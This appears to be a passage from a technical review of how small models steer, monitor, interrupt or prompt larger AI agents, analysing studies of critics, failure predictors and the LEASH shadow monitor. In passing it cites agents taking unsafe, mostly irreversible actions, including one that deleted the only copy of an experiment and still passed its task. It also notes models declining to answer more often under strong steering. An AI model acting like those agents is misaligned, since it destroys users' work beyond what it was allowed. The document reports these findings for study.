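Steering can make an answer more fluent and confident without making it true. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the question is who was the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Qwen3 1.7B alone produced nonsense, which the reward model scored at −23. With SIA, it named Rosa Parks in a clear paragraph, and the score rose to 12. But Claudette Colvin had refused in the same city nine months before Parks. The question comes from TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions. A value model has no untuned copy to cancel its errors, so if it has learned a misconception, it may steer answers towards that misconception.

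A weak steerer can also spoil answers that the large model would have got right. On a test of reasoning about dates, Fei and colleagues' method lowered OLMo 7B's score from 15.2% to 6.0%, using a 1B steerer that scored 4.3% alone. The steering must have spoiled at least 60% of the answers OLMo 7B would have got right. In *CPT* (2024), a 13B model under proxy tuning scored 0.8 to 2.3 points lower on three tests than its 7B steerer did alone. *Improving Proxy Transfer via Intermediate Proxy Tuning* reports that when the two models' knowledge differs greatly, the combination can do worse than either model alone.

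Stronger steering often makes answers worse. When Liu and colleagues raised the steering strength α from 0.2 to 2.0, answers on TruthfulQA kept getting more truthful, but they became less informative above 0.4, probably because the model declined to answer more often. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), stronger guidance raised the reward model's scores, but the share of comparisons that GPT-4 judged as wins or ties fell below 40%. Capping the reward for each token at a low value prevented this.

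Some errors in a reward are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer, which still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no damage. Errors that favour particular kinds of bad answer are dangerous, because stronger steering produces more of those answers.

Proxy tuning can also magnify noise in very small probabilities. If one model assigns a token a probability of one in a million and another assigns it one in ten thousand, the ratio is 100, even though both estimates may be unreliable. Mitchell and colleagues tried ignoring the ratios for unlikely tokens. A mild version reduced factual errors only from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, and stricter versions increased them.

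Mismatched vocabularies are now less of an obstacle. If two models divide text into different tokens, the program can't add their scores directly. Zhang and colleagues matched each token to the token in the other vocabulary with the most similar spelling, and their Qwen steerer improved models from three other families on a mathematics test. Fei and colleagues avoided the problem by inserting whole words, and the byte-by-byte method mentioned earlier avoids it by working with units smaller than tokens.

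### Access to the large model

Proxy tuning and SIA need the large model's token probabilities at every step, and they need a way to add a token and request the next one. Liu and colleagues could test GPT-3.5 only on questions with one-letter answers, because OpenAI's interface showed the five most probable tokens but couldn't continue a partly written answer.

Access to newer commercial models can be even more limited. On OpenAI's developer forum, a post in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message for the GPT-5 series that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer gets them by turning reasoning off, which would make the agent less capable at hard tasks. If an outside developer has only a text interface, a small model has to steer through written advice. Users of open-weight models have full access, but they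 can also train those models directly, so steering's main remaining advantage is that tuning a small model costs less.

None of these studies tests an agent on a long task. Hu and colleagues stopped each answer at 256 tokens. Zhang and colleagues allowed 8,192, but for a single answer without tools. Fei and colleagues leave open whether their method can handle even instructions with several subtasks. In an agent's work, a changed token might be part of a file name or a command, and the change would affect every later step. SIA also intervenes only where the agent is uncertain, so it would not correct mistakes the agent made confidently.

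## A small failure predictor that interrupts an agent

Unlike SIA, a critic that watches an agent's actions can catch mistakes the agent makes confidently, but it needs a rule for when to step in. Vasudev and colleagues' 0.6B-parameter critic stepped in whenever it predicted a high risk of failure. Its predictions were accurate in testing, but the interruptions usually made the agent less successful.

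### What the critic learned and what it could do

The researchers trained the critic on 7,636 steps that agents took on HotPotQA and on GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing and tool use. They labeled each step only with the outcome of the whole run, so a sensible step in a run that later failed was labeled a failure. They used 158 tasks for training, 19 for tuning and the other 21 for testing.

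The AUROC of 0.936 therefore comes from 1,372 steps on just 21 tasks, and it pools early and late steps. An agent still searching after ten steps is probably more likely to fail than one that has just started, so part of the score may come from late steps, when failure is easier to predict and there is less time to prevent it. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that a different signal, the confidence agents state at each step of web research, predicted failure better at the end of a run than halfway through. Its AUROC averaged 0.85 at the last step but was no higher than 0.60 at the halfway point.

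The three agents were Qwen3 8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. GLM-4.7 has 355 billion parameters, almost 600 times as many as the critic. The researchers tested them on 100 HotPotQA tasks, 30 GAIA tasks and 202 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores that the critic had not seen in training.

An agent could take up to 15 actions per task, and the critic could interrupt it up to three times, when it predicted a chance of failure above 60%. The researchers tested four variants, combining each kind of interruption (undoing the last action or adding a generic warning) with either the critic's raw predictions or calibrated ones, rescaled to match actual failure rates more closely.

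### When interrupting pays

The researchers measured the critic's effect by running each task with and without it. For example, the results for Qwen3 8B on HotPotQA were as follows.

| | Fails with critic | Succeeds with critic |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails alone** | 35 | 7 |
| **Succeeds alone** | 11 | 47 |

On its own, the agent failed 42 tasks, and it succeeded on 7 of these with the critic, so the recovery rate *r* is 17%. The agent succeeded on 58 tasks on its own, and it failed 11 of these with the critic, so the disruption rate *d* is 19%. Overall, the agent completed four fewer tasks with the critic.

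By the formula given earlier, where *p* is the share of tasks the agent fails alone, interrupting helps if

$$p\,r > (1-p)\,d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

Here the threshold is 0.19 / (0.17 + 0.19), or 53%. The agent failed only 42% of the tasks, so the interruptions did more harm than good. The condition is hard to meet when the agent is good. If an agent succeeds on 80% of its tasks, *r* has to be more than four times *d* before interrupting helps.

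Before the full ALFWorld test, the researchers ran a pilot on 50 of the household tasks. Qwen3 8B failed about 89% of them alone, and the interruptions had a recovery rate of about 12% and a disruption rate of about 56%. The threshold is 0.56 / 0.68, or 82%, which is below the failure rate. The expected change is

$$0.89 \times 0.12 - 0.11 \times 0.56 \approx 0.045$$

or a gain of about 4.5 points. The critic spoiled more than half of the agent's successes and still came out ahead, because there were so few successes to spoil.

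MiniMax-M2.1 is at the other extreme. Vasudev and colleagues report 7.3 disruptions for every recovery. If *d* were 7.3 times *r*, the threshold would be 7.3 / 8.3, or 88%. However, the 7.3 is a ratio of tasks, not of rates, and on HotPotQA this agent had more successes to disrupt than failures to recover. The paper's other HotPotQA results imply an *r* of about 11% and a *d* of about 46%, which puts the threshold at 81%. MiniMax failed only 36% of these tasks, so interrupting it was a bad idea by either calculation. (The paper also lists 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions for MiniMax on HotPotQA and GAIA combined, but those counts would mean almost no net loss, which contradicts its main results.)

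### Large losses and one small gain

The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed, averaged over repeated runs. The ranges cover raw and calibrated predictions.

| Benchmark | Agent | Alone | Last action undone | Warning added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen3 8B | 57.0 | 53.3–54.7 | 49.7–51.3 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 68.7–70.3 | 66.7–67.3 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.0–38.5 | 34.7–36.7 |
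| GAIA | Qwen3 8B | 18.9 | 12.2–14.5 | 8.9–10.0 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3–27.8 | 23.3–31.1 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 13.3–16.7 | 12.2–14.4 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3 8B | 5.8 | 6.9–7.9 | 7.8–8.6 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.0–15.8 | 13.4–15.3 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 15.8–16.6 | 15.3–16.5 |

The paper's headline losses for MiniMax, about 26 points on HotPotQA and 30 on GAIA, come from the least harmful of the four variants. The most harmful variants lowered its scores by 29 points on HotPotQA and 34.5 on GAIA.

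Interruptions didn't always help agents that failed often. On its own, Qwen3 8B failed 81% of the GAIA tasks, but every variant made it worse. In a side experiment on 30 software issues, the same model had to write each repair in a single answer and failed 90% of the time. Undoing its answer lowered its success rate from 10.0% to 7.8%, and warnings made no difference.

On ALFWorld, Qwen3 8B improved the most, by 2.8 points, or five to six more tasks out of 202. The other two agents barely changed. The researchers treat the 2.8-point gain as evidence that the predictor helped, but not of how much, because the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 4 points or more.

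The pilot predicted a gain on ALFWorld, which the researchers count as a correct prediction, but it was a poor guide to the size of the gain. Applying the formula to the pilot's own rates only reproduces the 4.7-point gain that the pilot measured. On the full set of tasks, the agent alone failed 94% of the time. At that failure rate, the pilot's *r* and *d* imply a gain of about 8 points, but undoing actions gained only one or two. The pilot's disruption rate was also based on very few cases. If the researchers ran each of the 50 tasks three times, as in the main experiment, the agent alone succeeded only 16 times, and the 56% disruption rate means that nine of those successes became failures.

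### Why early interruptions did most of the harm

Vasudev and colleagues found that in every task where the critic made the agent fail, the agent alone would have succeeded within its first two steps. One question asked for a Cantonese slang term that can mean "ghost man" and also refers to Westerners. Alone, Qwen3 8B immediately gave the right answer, "gweilo". When the critic was added, it interrupted the model three times, and the model finally answered in Chinese characters, which didn't match the expected answer.

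One interruption often led to another. For example, when asked which star of the television series *Roseanne* is in *Scream 2*, the agent had the right answer immediately, but an interruption led it to search. The search triggered more interruptions, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. On HotPotQA, the share of tasks that MiniMax left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%, more than enough to explain its lower score.

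Interrupting an agent may be unnecessary even when it has made a real mistake. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors that agents made on computer and web tasks, and found that the agents corrected 725 of them without help. Half of the corrections took no more than two steps on computer tasks and three on web tasks. The researchers built a predictor of which errors would go uncorrected. Only about 70% of the errors it flagged did, so roughly three in ten interruptions based on it would be unnecessary.

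More serious mistakes are harder to recover from. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counted only mistakes that took the agent off any path to a solution, and found that agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of such runs. The rate was 72% in software engineering, where failing tests reveal mistakes, but 19% in computer use. A critic should therefore help more on tasks where the environment gives the agent little feedback.

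Vasudev and colleagues estimate that banning interruptions in the first two steps would recover 2 to 3 points on the tasks where interrupting does harm. But on ALFWorld, the gain from interrupting disappeared when they allowed only late interruptions. Qwen3 8B scored 4.3% when its actions were undone and 5.8% when it was warned, compared with 5.8% alone. The early interruptions that spoiled easy questions apparently also helped with household tasks.

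### Is the prediction or the interruption to blame?

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the main problem is how agents respond to correction, and that better prediction would help little. Several of their experiments support this.

The researchers replaced the critic with random interruptions at the same rate. On HotPotQA, Qwen3 8B scored 49.0% with random interruptions and 51.0% with the critic, compared with 57.0% without interruptions. They also varied the level of predicted risk that triggered an interruption, but the best setting, 70%, still scored only 54%. The 14B critics were no better at predicting failure, although the researchers never tested them as interrupters.

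Replacing the generic warning with a short explanation written by the agent's own model had mixed effects. It raised Qwen3 8B's score from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its score without warnings, but lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%.

The contrast between GLM-4.7 and MiniMax is the best evidence that the effect of interruptions depends on the agent. The researchers attribute GLM's robustness partly to calibration, which cut its interruptions from 2.50 per task to 0.73 but hardly changed MiniMax's. Even without calibration, though, GLM scored 70.3% with its actions undone at the higher rate, the same as it scored alone, while MiniMax lost 26 points at a similar rate.

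However, the experiment with random interruptions also suggests that the critic's timing was barely better than chance. In the run shown in the two-by-two table, the critic interrupted 78 of the 100 tasks at least three times, but the agent alone failed only 42. The agent had therefore solved at least 36 of the interrupted tasks alone. This is surprising because the critic had an AUROC of 0.98 on this agent's steps in the test set. One reason is that AUROC measures only how well a critic ranks failures above successes. A critic can rank them well and still put most successes above the 60% trigger.

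The researchers also calculated the effect of a perfect predictor, which would interrupt only the runs that would otherwise fail. The disruption rate would be zero, and the agents would gain 4 to 8 points on HotPotQA. This small maximum gain supports the view that better prediction can't produce large gains with these interruptions. Better prediction could still prevent large losses, since a perfect predictor would turn MiniMax's loss of 26 points into a gain of 4.

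### Choosing between finished attempts

A critic can also pick the better of two completed attempts by the agent. The table compares the best possible results of the two approaches on HotPotQA.

| Agent | Alone | Interrupted only when it would fail | Better of two finished attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 57.0 | 64.7 | 68.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 75.0 | 77.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 | 75.0 |

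Choosing between finished attempts could add 7 to 11 points. MiniMax alone fails 36 of every 100 tasks. Interrupting it rescues 4 of those tasks, while starting again rescues 11.

These figures also show how much an agent's results vary by chance. If Qwen3 8B fails on the first attempt and succeeds on the second in 11 of every 100 tasks, then on average it also succeeds first and fails second in another 11. In the two-by-two table, the critic appeared to rescue 7 tasks and spoil 11, and chance could account for all of those changes. Chance can't account for MiniMax's results, where about 30 of every 100 tasks changed from success to failure.

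Other studies have found similar variation. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that an agent using Claude Sonnet passed 24 tasks at least once in five repeats, but passed only 12 of them every time. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and results still varied when the models always picked their most probable token.

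The 0.6B critic doesn't seem to be good at picking the better of two attempts. When one attempt had succeeded and the other had failed, it picked the successful one in 7 of 11 cases for GLM-4.7 and 2 of 8 for Qwen3 8B. A stronger model isn't necessarily a good judge either. In *SkillTV-Bench* (2026), an agent succeeded on 22.9% of single attempts, and the success rate was slightly lower when GPT-5.2 chose one of ten attempts.

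With suitable training, a small model can choose well among an agent's attempts. Rahman and colleagues trained a 4B model called Scout on agent runs in which people had verified which steps were wrong. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, using Scout to choose among five attempts raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2%. On SWE-bench Verified, with about three attempts per task, the rate rose from 75.6% to 78.0%. Scout also chose better than the frontier models tested as judges. The agents were much more capable than those in the interruption study.

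Extra attempts cost money, but interruptions also use up steps. Li and colleagues compared two methods based on the agent's stated confidence. One makes the agent stop and rethink when its confidence drops during a task, and the other restarts the agent after it finishes if its final confidence is low. Restarting gave higher accuracy with a similar number of steps, for both agents and on all three research benchmarks.

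Choosing between attempts after they finish is only suitable when a failed attempt does no lasting damage. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in the runs they studied, and 75% of these were irreversible. In one run, the agent deleted the only copy of an experiment to free disk space and still passed the task.

### Testing a critic before using it

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a small pilot with the agent, tasks and type of interruption that a developer intends to use. The procedure below is theirs, with one addition to allow for chance variation.

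1. Choose 50 to 100 tasks typical of the intended use.
2. Run the agent alone on every task and record its failure rate, *p*. Run it alone a second time and count how many outcomes change. This second run is the addition.
3. Run the same tasks with the critic switched on.
4. Sort the outcomes into the two-by-two table and calculate *r*, *d* and the threshold *d* / (*r* + *d*).
5. Use the critic only if *p* is above the threshold by a safe margin. If *d* is larger than *r*, consider choosing between finished attempts instead.

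With three runs per task, the researchers could reliably detect effects of about 12 points on 30 tasks and 5 points on 100 tasks. A 50-task pilot would therefore have detected a large drop like MiniMax's, but could easily have missed a small gain like Qwen3 8B's 2.8 points on ALFWorld. The researchers say the test is mainly useful for showing when not to intervene.

A more precise method is to copy a run when the critic is about to interrupt, then continue one copy with the interruption and the other without it. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this 200 times. The interrupted copy scored higher in 74 pairs, lower in 25, and the same in the rest. Chance alone should produce about as many losses as wins, so these interruptions very probably helped.

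Their system first checks whether the agent needs help, then gives it advice about the specific problem detected, drawing on lessons from earlier recoveries. On WebShop, the average reward was 0.170 for the agent alone, 0.468 with the full system, and 0.136 with the system but without the check. The monitor and the agent were the same model, so this doesn't show that a small model can help a larger one. But these results, along with the gains from gentler guidance in *Steer, Don't Solve*, where a small critic comments every five or ten steps, suggest that the losses in the earlier study came partly from its crude interruptions.

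The earlier study tested only three agents in one software framework, all much less capable than today's best agents, so its values of *r* and *d* may not apply to current ones. A pilot's results can also become out of date when the agent improves. On the same tasks, Duan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 64.4% of its errors without help, compared with 43.8% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When an agent fails less often and corrects more of its own errors, a critic has fewer failing tasks to fix and is more likely to interrupt tasks that would have succeeded.

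## Weaker models that ask a stronger one to reconsider

A critic can also ask the agent to reconsider, without undoing its work or warning that it is about to fail. In two experiments from 2026, a weaker model prompted a stronger one in this way, and the reported scores rose in both. The gain could come from something the weaker model noticed or from giving the stronger model a second try. If the second try explains the gain, a simple program could request it without the weaker model.

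### A weak critic and a second answer

In Jin and colleagues' runtime experiment, the strong model answers each question, then answers it again after receiving the weak model's critique. Phi-4-mini (3.8B parameters) critiqued Phi-4's (14B) answers on GPQA Diamond and IFEval, and Qwen3 1.7B critiqued Qwen3 8B's answers on AIME.

The researchers report pass@*k*, the share of problems a model answers correctly at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If every attempt at every question had an independent 50% chance of being right, pass@2 would be 75%. Phi-4's pass@2 on GPQA was only 62.1%, because it tends to get the same questions right each time. A high pass@16 helps a user only if someone or something can pick the right answer out of the 16.

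| Test | Critique given to the strong model | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@8 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | None | 50.5 | 62.1 | 81.3 | 83.8 |
| | Ordinary | 52.0 | 66.7 | 86.4 | 90.4 |
| | Best | 51.5 | 66.2 | 87.4 | 92.4 |
| | Worst | 51.5 | 61.1 | 80.8 | 83.3 |
| IFEval | None | 61.6 | 68.0 | 75.5 | 77.8 |
| | Ordinary | 72.1 | 79.7 | 88.1 | 90.8 |
| | Best | 73.8 | 81.2 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
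| | Worst | 68.3 | 76.2 | 85.2 | 88.0 |
| AIME | None | 71.7 | 81.7 | 83.3 | 86.7 |
| | Ordinary | 75.0 | 81.7 | 85.0 | 90.0 |

On a single attempt, critiques led to about three more correct answers on the 198 GPQA questions and two more on the 60 AIME problems. Those gains could easily be chance, but the 10.5-point gain on IFEval is too large for that.

Even the "worst" critiques, chosen because they had turned a right answer into a wrong one, raised the single-attempt IFEval score from 61.6% to 68.3%. At face value, 6.7 points of the 10.5-point gain don't depend on the critique being good.

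There are two reasons to be careful with that figure. First, many problems had no critique that spoiled a right answer, so the "worst" rows presumably include many ordinary critiques. Second, the best and worst critiques should be the same at pass@1, where there is only one to choose from, yet their IFEval scores differ by 5.5 points. Either the selection didn't work as the paper describes, or two runs of the same procedure can differ by that much.

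On GPQA, the content of the critique seems to matter. With 16 attempts, the strong model scored 92.4% with the best critiques and 83.3% with the worst, which is slightly below its score with no critique. Picking out the best critiques requires an answer key, so these scores show how much a good critique could help but don't measure how often a weak model writes one.

### Counting the strong model's answers

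Each critiqued attempt uses two of the strong model's answers, so comparing equal numbers of answers means comparing pass@*k* with critiques to pass@2*k* without them. On IFEval, attempts with critiques still score higher at every number of answers (72.1% against 68.0% for two, 88.1% against 77.8% for sixteen). On AIME, they tie once and otherwise score lower, with 75.0% against 81.7% for two answers. On GPQA, they score lower at every number below sixteen, but higher at sixteen (86.4% against 83.8%).

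This comparison is a little unfair to the critiques, because two separate answers count as a success if either is right, while a critiqued attempt has to end on the right one. Someone who can't tell which of two GPQA answers is correct would rather have one revised answer. The comparison is realistic on IFEval, because a program can check most of the instructions, such as a minimum number of words.

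Pass@16 is a poor measure of understanding on a multiple-choice test. GPQA questions have four options, so 16 random guesses would include the right one 99% of the time. Anything that makes the strong model's answers more varied will therefore raise its pass@16. Ordinary critiques raised pass@16 by 6.6 points and pass@1 by only 1.5, as we would expect if they mostly made the model change its answer more often.

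### A second look without a critic

Jin and colleagues did not test a condition in which the strong model revises its answer without a critique. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) included such a control, comparing revisions made with a critique against revisions made from the answer alone. When Jin and colleagues select critiques for training, they don't rely on the revised answer being right because, they note, the critique may be "not actually responsible for the improvement".

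Other studies have measured how a second look alone changes a model's answers, and the effect depends heavily on the task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models revise their own answers without outside feedback. One task was SAT, in which the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which are hard to find but easy to check. Another was the multiple-choice part of HLE, where checking an answer is about as hard as finding it. Their counts of repaired and spoiled answers give these recovery and disruption rates for four of the models.

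| Model | SAT: recovery | SAT: disruption | HLE: recovery | HLE: disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | under 1% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | under 1% | 19% | 52% |

On SAT, the models corrected most of their mistakes and changed very few right answers to wrong ones. On HLE, they abandoned more than half of their right answers, but their scores still rose by 2.5 to 7 points because they had so few right answers to begin with.

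IFEval is more like SAT, and GPQA is more like HLE. If the gains in the weak-critic experiment came entirely from the second attempt, they should be large on IFEval and small on GPQA. Jin and colleagues found this pattern.

There is some direct evidence on IFEval too, from *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), in which models reasoned step by step and then reflected on their own drafts without a critic. Qwen2.5 7B met 63.6% of the constraints when it answered directly and 74.3% after reflecting, a gain of 10.7 points. But only seven of the 13 models scored higher after reflecting than when they answered directly. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 85.6% to 84.3%, and Llama 3 8B fell by 10 points. Reflecting without a critic can produce a gain as large as the weak critic's, but whether it would do so for Phi-4 is unknown.

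In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had Qwen2.5 1.5B attempt the MATH-500 mathematics problems, then try again with a fixed sentence added that told it to wait and reconsider. Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6% over 320,000 pairs of attempts. The model corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right answers to wrong ones, a difference far too large to be chance.

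However, those counts mean that the model corrected 23% of its wrong answers and changed 23% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its score rose only because it had twice as many wrong answers as right ones to begin with. At the same rates, the sentence would lower the score of any model that already solved more than half of the problems. The gains were larger on problems where the model had been uncertain the first time, so asking it to reconsider only when it is uncertain may work better.

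The wording of a request to reconsider can also do harm by itself. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) tested five wordings on 11 models using BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral wording lowered it least, and wordings that pushed the model to switch its answer lowered it more.

### When the content of a critique matters

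Accurate feedback can improve an answer far more than simply asking a model to revise it. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) graded answers to 1,000 hard problems against checklists. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points over five rounds of revision without guidance. When the researchers told the models which checklist items they had missed, most of the large ones passed 90%, and Claude Opus 4.1 gained almost 80 points. These models could fix their answers but couldn't find what was wrong without help.

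That feedback came from the answer key, so no critic could offer better. A weak critic has to find the faults itself, often in work it couldn't have produced. The missing control would measure where a weak critic's feedback falls between a bare request to reconsider and a perfect checklist.

Making the critic larger doesn't necessarily help. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), a judge model rated larger critics' critiques as better on writing tasks, but the revised texts were hardly better on average. Using a larger model to revise made much more difference. This may mean that a small critic is good enough, or that the revisers weren't getting much from critics of either size.

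*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) comes closer to a proper control. It compares an agent's second attempt guided by a critic's diagnosis with a fresh attempt given the same computing budget, and the diagnosis consistently led to larger gains. However, the agent with the diagnosis revised its earlier attempt while the other started over, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the diagnosis from the benefit of revising. The critic was also trained alongside the agent, whereas Jin and colleagues used critics as released.

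*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) compared feedback on code with a placebo, a message of the same form but with no useful content. Very small models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) retried programming problems they had failed, with either information about the error or the placebo, and had four tries in each condition. On 40 stubborn problems, the models passed the public tests on 10 with real information and on 12 with the placebo. The sample is too small to show that the two work equally well, and the models were using information about their own errors, not a weaker model's request to reconsider. But without the placebo, the 10 successes would have looked like evidence that the feedback worked.

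The same design would suit the weak-critic experiment. Phi-4 would revise the same first answers under three conditions: with Phi-4-mini's critique, with only a request to check the answer, and with a critique of similar length written for a different question. Any gain in the first condition beyond the gains in the other two would come from the content of Phi-4-mini's critique.

### A weaker agent that shadows Claude Opus 5

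The second experiment avoids part of this problem because the weaker model gives no advice. In *LEASH*, Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested their system on OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, such as making the fonts in a presentation consistent. The weaker agent in the main test was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. It completed 37.4% of the 262 tasks alone, while the stronger model, Claude Opus 5, completed 72.9%.

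The weaker agent starts each task and hands over to Opus if it seems likely to fail. After the handover, the weaker model acts as a "shadow". On Opus's first step and every third step after that, it reads what Opus has done so far and works out what it would do next in Opus's place. The system examines only the weaker model's hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model produces its next token. It doesn't carry out the shadow's action or show it to Opus.

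To interpret these numbers, the researchers first ran the weaker agent on 99 other tasks and recorded its hidden state at every step. They labeled each step by whether the agent had achieved the subgoal it was working on, as judged by another copy of Opus. They then calculated the average state for successes and the average for failures. A new state *h* gets the score

$$u(h) = d_{\text{success}}^2(h) - d_{\text{failure}}^2(h)$$

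where *d* is the distance to each average. This is a Mahalanobis distance, which counts a difference for less if the states normally vary a lot in that direction. A high score means that the new state looks more like the past failures.

Suppose the hidden state were a single number that averaged 0 in successes and 2 in failures, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. A state of 1.5 would be 1.5 from the successes and 0.5 from the failures, so its score would be 2.25 − 0.25 = 2. If both groups followed a bell curve and were equally common, the chance of failure would be

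$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-u/2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1}} \approx 73\%$$

The method's averages and distance measure are fitted to labeled examples, although Wang and colleagues call it "training-free". It uses no gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of weights that trains a neural network, and is equivalent to linear discriminant analysis, a statistical classifier from the 1930s. A developer would have to collect and label the 99 runs, and do so again for a different weaker agent.

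If a score is higher than those of 90% of the earlier steps, the system drops the action Opus was about to take. It then asks Opus what its recent actions have achieved, whether its current approach can finish the task, and what it will do differently if not. Opus chooses again with higher reasoning effort. The message is neutral and allows Opus to carry on as before. The system can interrupt Opus up to six times per task, but it stops once two interruptions have changed Opus's action.

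The weaker model therefore contributes only the timing of when Opus stops to think harder. If shadowing works, either the weaker model is good at choosing that moment, or Opus benefits from stopping at almost any moment.

### Where the extra successes came from

Adding the shadow raised the success rate from 67.9% to 73.7%, for less than one extra cent per task. On the 31 tasks where the shadow intervened, the system succeeded 64.5% of the time, compared with 48.4% on the same tasks without a shadow. But most of the overall gain came from tasks where the shadow did nothing, according to task counts calculated from the paper's percentages.

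| What happened in the run with a shadow | Tasks | Solved with shadow | Solved without shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow intervened | 31 | 20 | 15 |
| Opus took over, shadow never intervened | 137 | 102 | 95 |
| Opus never took over | 94 | 71 | 68 |
| All tasks | 262 | 193 | 178 |

The run with a shadow solved 15 more tasks, 10 of them in the two rows with no intervention. In the second row alone, the difference is 5 points. A shadow that only watches can't change the outcome, so that gap must come from chance or from something else that differed between the runs.

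*WatchPoint* (2026) contains a similar accidental test. It compares two sets of web-development runs, one with a simulated user who gave feedback only after a failed first attempt. The first attempts should have matched, but on 113 of 980 tasks they succeeded in one set and failed in the other.

In the LEASH experiment, the two runs also differed in which tasks Opus worked on. Opus took over 168 tasks in the run with a shadow, but only 131 of those in the run without one. On those 131 tasks, the scores were almost equal, at 91 and 89 successes. Opus solved 31 of the other 37 tasks in the run with a shadow, while the weaker agent kept them in the run without one and solved 21. The shadow starts work only after the handover, so it can't have caused the difference in which tasks Opus took over, which accounts for 10 of the 15 extra successes.

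The run without a shadow may also have scored low by chance. Another version with no shadow and a simpler rule for handing over scored 71.7%, only 2 points below the full system.

That leaves the 31 tasks where the shadow intervened, with a net gain of five. Even if those five were the only tasks whose outcome changed, all five would change in the same direction by chance one time in 16. Some of the 31 may also be tasks that Opus never took over in the other run. But the comparison could understate the benefit, because the shadow intervened when its score suggested that a run was in trouble, and the other run of the same task may never have got into that trouble.

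Some evidence suggests that the shadow picks out hard tasks. Working alone, Opus solved 16 of the 31 tasks where the shadow intervened (52%) and 102 of the 137 where it didn't (74%). But hard tasks probably take more steps, and a shadow that checks every third step has more chances to intervene in a long run, so even random interventions would be more common on hard tasks.

The score is a weak guide to single steps. Wang and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.58 for two other weaker agents' own steps, only a little better than guessing. The score is probably less accurate for Opus, because Opus works differently from the agents in the runs used to fit it. An early check gave an AUROC of 0.997 because steps from the same task appeared in both the fitting and the test data, and the researchers rightly dismissed the result as an artefact.

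None of this counts against the first half of the system. For all four weaker agents the researchers tried, handing over tasks by this score beat handing over the same share at random by 6.6 to 11.9 points. The evidence for shadowing is much weaker, and they list as a limitation that its effect "is not causally isolated".

### Reconsidering at random moments

Testing whether the weaker model's timing matters requires comparing it with random timing. Wang and colleagues did this for the handover but not for the shadow. On the tasks that the system most often handed over, the success rate was 64.6% with the original timing and 60.4% with shuffled timing, and the original timing also cost 15% less.

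Such a test would need three versions of the system, all starting from the point where Opus takes over.

1. Opus reconsiders when the shadow's score is high.
2. Opus reconsiders equally often, with the same message and the same extra effort, but at random steps.
3. Opus never stops to reconsider, but spends the same amount of extra computation on its ordinary steps.

The random steps should fall as early or late in the task as the shadow's do, because a pause at step 40 may have a different effect from one at step 4. If the first two versions did equally well and both beat the third, stopping to reconsider would be useful, but a timer could replace the weaker model. If all three did equally well, the benefit would come from the extra computation. The first version would have to clearly beat both others to show that the weaker model can help detect when Opus is going wrong.

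Earlier evidence doesn't settle which result to expect. Vasudev and colleagues' failure predictor did little better than random interruptions. In *Adaptive Triggering for Bias Correction in LLM Reasoning* (2026), by contrast, timing made a clear difference, although the model did best when left alone. Without interventions, GPT-4o mini answered 92.1% of questions correctly on part of a test of social bias. Interventions on a fixed schedule cut this to 82.9%, while interventions triggered by signs of bias in the reasoning cut it only to 90.1%. The triggered version intervened 40% less often, which is too small a difference to explain why it lost 2 points instead of 9.

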